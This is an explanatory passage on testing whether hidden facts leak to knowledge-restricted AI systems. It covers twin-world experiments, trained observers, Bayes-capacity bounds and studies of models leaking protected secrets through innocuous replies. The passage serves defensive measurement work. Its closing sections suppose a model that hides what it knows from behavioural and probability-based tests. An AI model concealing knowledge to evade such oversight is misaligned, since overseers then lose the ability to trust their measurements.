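### Why it takes two runs

Suppose a depot request arrives in a file called `job_17`. One request isn't enough to tell whether the file's name depends on the cargo. If the operator changes only the cargo and the name becomes `job_23`, the cargo may have affected the view.

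If the system involves chance, the name might have changed anyway, so testers also run the same world twice to see how often the results differ. This comparison can still miss a leak, as Bounite and Iklassov point out in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026). Suppose the AI sees the word "urgent" with probability 0.5 in the first world and 0.6 in the second. Two runs of the first world will differ half the time, and so will one run of each world. To detect the leak, testers have to run each world many times and compare how often each view appears.

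The test also has to include every tool the AI uses. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, tested AI agents in Minecraft, where standard tools can find ores the agent has never seen. They built pairs of worlds with an ore sealed behind a wall, in a different place in each world, and ran the same script in both. With tools restricted to what the agent had seen, the script acted identically in both worlds. With standard tools, it dug up the ore, which confirmed that the test could detect a leak.

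In another experiment, Yi and colleagues restricted what two models could see and ask about, but left their tools unrestricted. The models still got 70 and 98 percent of the advantage that full access gave them. One model called a tunnelling tool 851 times, and in 737 of those calls the tool returned a target's coordinates before breaking any blocks.

### Characters who know too much

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) used paired worlds to test whether a model can speak as if it didn't know something. The models played characters in 480 short scenes. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The character doesn't speak Spanish, but the model understands the sentence. A companion then asks what the mechanics said.

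Each scene has a twin with a different object and place and no other change. The score is

*D* = (share of replies that use the scene's own hidden fact) − (share that use the twin's).

A character who guesses "the basement" whatever the mechanics say gains in one twin and loses in the other, so guesses cancel out.

Across 11 open-weight models, the rate at which characters used speech in a language they didn't know was 67 percentage points above this baseline (95 percent interval 64.9 to 68.5). For speech they couldn't hear, it was 72 points above (69.0 to 75.5). Yet when asked directly, ten of the 11 models correctly answered that the character didn't understand the foreign speech in at least 87 percent of scenes.

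Zhang then compared ways of stopping the leak. The table shows the score in percentage points for six of the models.

| What the model received | Unheard speech | Foreign speech | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scene, with a mark on what the character can't perceive | 57 | 31 | 46 | 57 |
| The same, plus a written rule | 34 | 32 | 27 | 31 |
| The whole scene, which the model filtered itself before replying | 48 | 2 | 22 | 5 |
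| Only what the character could perceive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Withholding the fact stopped the leak in every case, while instructions only reduced it or had no effect. Self-filtering also removed permitted information, such as foreign speech that the character understood.

The best replacement for a hidden fact was its visible part, such as "Alex appears to put something away". In a test of four models, characters who received these replacements always reported the visible part when asked. When Zhang deleted the events entirely, the characters reported the visible part only 32 percent of the time. An operator can likewise replace a client's name with "a client" instead of sending the name and telling the AI to ignore it.

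### A reader trained to find the secret

A model can also reveal a secret without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a guessing game. A challenger gives a model background text in which a certain statement is either true or false. An observer sends the model *k* ordinary requests, reads the replies and guesses whether the statement is true.

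The observer practises beforehand on background texts it has written itself, so it can learn how the model's replies differ between the two cases. Its best guess is then the answer *b* that makes the replies most likely:

*b′* = the *b* that maximises Π<sub>*i*</sub> P(*r<sub>i</sub>* | *p<sub>i</sub>*, *b*),

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th request and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reply.

Fairoze and colleagues gave eight models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as lists of random numbers, and trained small language models to read the replies. The small models recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recovered 82 percent of four-digit secrets from Opus, where a random guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. Two of the eight models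 had no detectable leaks when the secret had four or more digits.

This probably happens because the models avoid the number they are protecting, as some of Holtzman and West's models avoided their secret words. Stronger instructions can make this worse. When Opus received a long, formal confidentiality policy, the observer got 64 percent of digits right, compared with 5 percent for a one-line request to keep the number private. The replies also contain other clues. In a test with one-digit secrets and real users' prompts, an observer identified the secret 61 percent of the time even after the researchers had deleted every digit from Opus's replies.

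Another experiment used facts about a fictional person, such as health conditions and financial events. The observer had to tell whether a given fact was in Opus's background text. Its advantage (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked only for explicit mentions. In one case, the trained observer detected that Opus had been told about two books on adoption, although Opus's email was about productivity at work and never mentioned the books.

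### Making the restricted AI the reader

Testing what a knowledge-restricted AI can learn requires swapping the roles in this game, so that the operator writes the text and the AI is the observer.

The operator of the air-freight firm first chooses which hidden facts to vary. The release policy gives a good starting list: the cargo, the client and the season.

To test whether information about the cargo leaks, the operator prepares two complete sets of company records, one for a vaccine delivery firm and one for a furniture delivery firm. The two sets have to agree on all 66 distances, or the test will count a permitted release as a leak. Each set also has to be internally consistent, because sofa invoices in the vaccine firm's records would make the test unrealistic.

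Twins can differ in length as well as content. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, found that replacing a block of text with a longer or shorter one can change a model's predictions just by shifting the position of later words. Lorup therefore used replacements of the same length. An operator should do this in some trials but not all, because if a longer client name makes the AI's file longer, the file's length reveals something about the name, and same-length trials would miss that leak.

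For each trial, the operator tosses a coin to choose a world, and the usual people and programs prepare the request. Someone who knows the firm's real cargo can't prepare a faithful request for a world where the cargo is different, so the clerks must have seen only that trial's records. The operator saves everything the AI would receive, including file names, error messages and arrival times.

The observer then has to guess which world that view came from. One good observer is a classifier trained on labelled examples from earlier trials. Another is a copy of the AI with the same tools and time to think. The operator has to delete this copy afterwards, because labelled examples teach it about the facts the test is meant to protect.

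If the AI's outputs affect later messages, the operator can run a copy in each world with the same random seed. The two copies send the same outputs as long as they have seen the same things, so the first difference in what they see comes from the difference between the worlds. This works only if the rest of the system also makes the same random choices in both worlds.

The operator can use two controls to check that the test works. The first is to plant a small leak, such as one extra space in every vaccine request, and see whether the observer finds it. The second is to shuffle the labels and train the observer again, which should reduce it to guessing. When Fairoze and colleagues shuffled the labels, their observers' advantage fell to 0.02 or less.

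### From samples to a number

If the two worlds are equally likely and an observer who sees the view guesses right with probability *s*, the view multiplies the observer's chance of success by 2*s*. For the best possible observer, 2*s* equals the Bayes capacity of the channel for those two worlds. No observer does better, so log₂(2*s*) is a lower bound on the capacity in bits.

With more than two worlds, the quantity to estimate is the Bayes risk, the error rate of the best possible observer:

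*R* = 1 − *S*(*W* | *Q*).

The simplest method counts how often each view appears in each world. It works for a system with few possible views, but free-text requests are almost never identical, and counting can't help with a view that hasn't appeared before. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) instead uses as its guess the secret that produced the most similar recorded view. In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, this method came close to the true Bayes risk after 333 examples, while counting needed 35,016.

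Cherubin and colleagues also built a system in which similar outputs came from different secrets, and counting needed fewer examples in that case. No method can guarantee an accurate estimate for every possible system from a limited sample, so their program runs several methods and selects the one whose estimate settles fastest.

To get a firm lower limit on the leak, the operator should fix the observer and then score it on new trials. Suppose it guesses the cargo correctly in 600 of 1,000 trials. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses for a similar purpose, gives 95 percent confidence that the observer's true success rate is at least 57 percent. The channel's capacity is then at least log₂(1.14), or about 0.19 bits.

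A score of 500 would not rule out a small leak, because the observer's true success rate could still be 52.6 percent. If the AI received 1,500 independent requests with clues this weak and went with the answer most of them suggested, it would be right about the cargo roughly 98 percent of the time. An operator who plans to send many requests should therefore test whole months of messages as well as single ones.

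Sometimes the operator can recognise a leak on sight, for example when a deterministic program produces different files for two twins. Suppose 1,000 independent pairs show no leak. If leaks occurred at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1,000</sup> ≈ 0.003,

so the operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. At 1,500 requests a month, a rate of 0.3 percent would still mean four or five leaks.

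The calculation requires independent trials. If the 1,000 requests came from only ten templates, and either all or none of the requests from each template leak, the operator effectively has ten trials and the limit rises to 26 percent.

### What the tests miss

A test covers only the facts that someone thought to vary. An operator who changes only the cargo will not discover that the request's arrival time depends on the weather. Similarly, Bounite and Iklassov point out that finding no effect for the values tried does not rule out an effect for others. Generating many pairs automatically helps. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues used random testing to find counterexamples for more than 45 bugs in information-flow designs (*Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, 2014). But random tests can miss a leak that an AI could trigger only with one unusual output.

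The result also depends on what the observer can detect. If Fairoze and colleagues had looked only for explicit mentions, they would have missed most of the leak about personal facts. A future AI may notice clues that today's observers can't. The event-recall test for historical models has a similar weakness, because a model with poor recall looks cleaner than it is.

A behavioural test can also fail because a model may know a fact without showing it. Five of the six proprietary models in Zhang's study rarely used what their characters couldn't perceive, but all six could translate the hidden facts at least 92 percent of the time. This restraint was also fragile, since changing the prompt's format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak about unheard speech from 0 to 21 points.

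Lorup found the same problem with planted strings. In a system where one AI role wrote private notes, Lorup added random strings and absurd claims to the notes and checked whether a second role repeated them. It never did, even when it could read the notes. Lorup then swapped the notes for others and measured whether the second role's text became less likely. By this measure, the notes influenced the second role's text in 54.4 percent of cases when it could read them and 13.6 percent when it couldn't.

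Measuring a model's probabilities can reveal knowledge that it doesn't express, although a model trying to hide its knowledge might learn to control them too. Comparing the recorded views avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on the AI revealing anything. The AI's behaviour is more useful as a second check, in case the operator has left something out of the recorded view.

### A proven limit beside a tested one

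Suppose the firm's software can send only 1,024 different views, and an observer's guesses about the cargo give a lower limit of 0.19 bits on the capacity. The counting argument gives an upper limit of 10 bits.

If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, something is wrong with the proof, the software or the test. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) uses this rule to check claims of differential privacy. Under noninterference the upper limit is zero, so any reliable evidence of a leak refutes a claim of noninterference.

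When the limits are close, the operator knows how much the system leaks. A wide gap can mean that the system leaks less than the proof allows, or that the tests are too weak to find the leak. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) shows this ambiguity in DP-SGD, a standard way to train a model with differential privacy. Earlier tests had found leaks within 30 percent of DP-SGD's proven limit. When Modi and colleagues added a filter that removes suspicious training examples, the measured leak fell to about zero in their main tests, while the proven limit stayed the same.

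The filter may have made training much more private, or the test may have missed some of the leak, because testers usually plant unusual examples, which the filter is good at removing. Modi and colleagues also tried examples designed to get past the filter and still found an improvement, but they accept that better tests might find more leakage. An operator with a wide gap can try stronger observers or look for a tighter proof. Until one of these narrows the gap, the operator should plan for a leak of 10 bits, because the next test may raise the lower limit.
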